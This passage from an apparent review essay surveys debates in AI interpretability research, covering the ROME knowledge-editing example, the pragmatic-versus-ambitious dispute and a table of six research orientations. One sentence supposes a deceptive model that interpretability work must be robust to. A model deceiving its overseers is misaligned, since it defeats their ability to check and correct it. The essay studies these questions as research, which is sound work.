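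Nanda told Wiblin about a similar problem. The ROME paper edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and the model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. According to Nanda, the edit had added a much stronger signal for Rome without removing the old information, although it looked like a change to the stored fact. When someone wrote "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". A correct account of the edit would have given researchers a reason to test unrelated questions.

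In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh rejects a compromise: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Joshi and colleagues offer one because they think different tasks require different amounts of understanding. A yes-or-no classifier only needs activations in which the two groups are easy to separate. To steer a model, researchers must isolate the set of dimensions that represents a concept, and to edit its knowledge, they must isolate individual elements within that set. On this view, researchers can steer a model without explaining all of it, but they need to know which explanations their evidence has ruled out.

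Pragmatic researchers can reply that understanding without use is impossible to check. The DeepMind team warns that researchers easily fool themselves, and wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks too. Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding isn't an artefact of the analysis. The pragmatic argument fits the history of SAEs, but it goes too far if "use" means a practical application, because Gao's tests could show that a circuit is wrong even if nobody had a use for it. The DeepMind team also accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task, so both sides could often run the same experiment and disagree only about whether its question was worth asking.

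### Disagreement within each community

Barez and colleagues divide current research into six orientations, which they say researchers can combine:

| Orientation | Aim | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | To make AI safer without complete understanding | Results on proxy tasks |
| Ambitious | To give a complete causal account | Faithfulness of the explanation |
| Developmental | To explain how abilities form during training | Whether measurable changes match the formation of mechanisms |
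| Across time | To predict and influence what a model will learn | Accuracy of forecasts and effects of interventions |
| Introspective | To have models explain themselves | Agreement between the model's reports and its mechanisms |
| Automated | To use AI to analyse models on a large scale | Coverage and faithfulness |

They expect pragmatic work to have an effect sooner, but rate ambitious work as more robust to a deceptive model. These ratings are judgements, and the high robustness rating for ambitious work depends on researchers achieving an understanding that nobody has yet.

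The table doesn't sort the orientations by community, and their defenders don't split into academic and safety camps either. Nanda and Gao both come from the safety community, but they disagree about the value of complete understanding. Members of the DeepMind team also disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs. At Anthropic, Lindsey's team explores a question freely until it understands what is happening, and often uses a practical task only as a final check.

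Academics disagree too. David Bau defended curiosity-driven research in December 2025, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept the need for exploratory work but want researchers to keep track of what that work makes possible. In explainable AI (XAI), DARPA's programme tested explanations on users, while Rudin wanted models whose workings people could follow.

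A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only ideas likely to prove useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements. The DeepMind team thinks some researchers should continue with undirected work, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it most. The team also says it is hard to tell how many people are working on complete reverse engineering.
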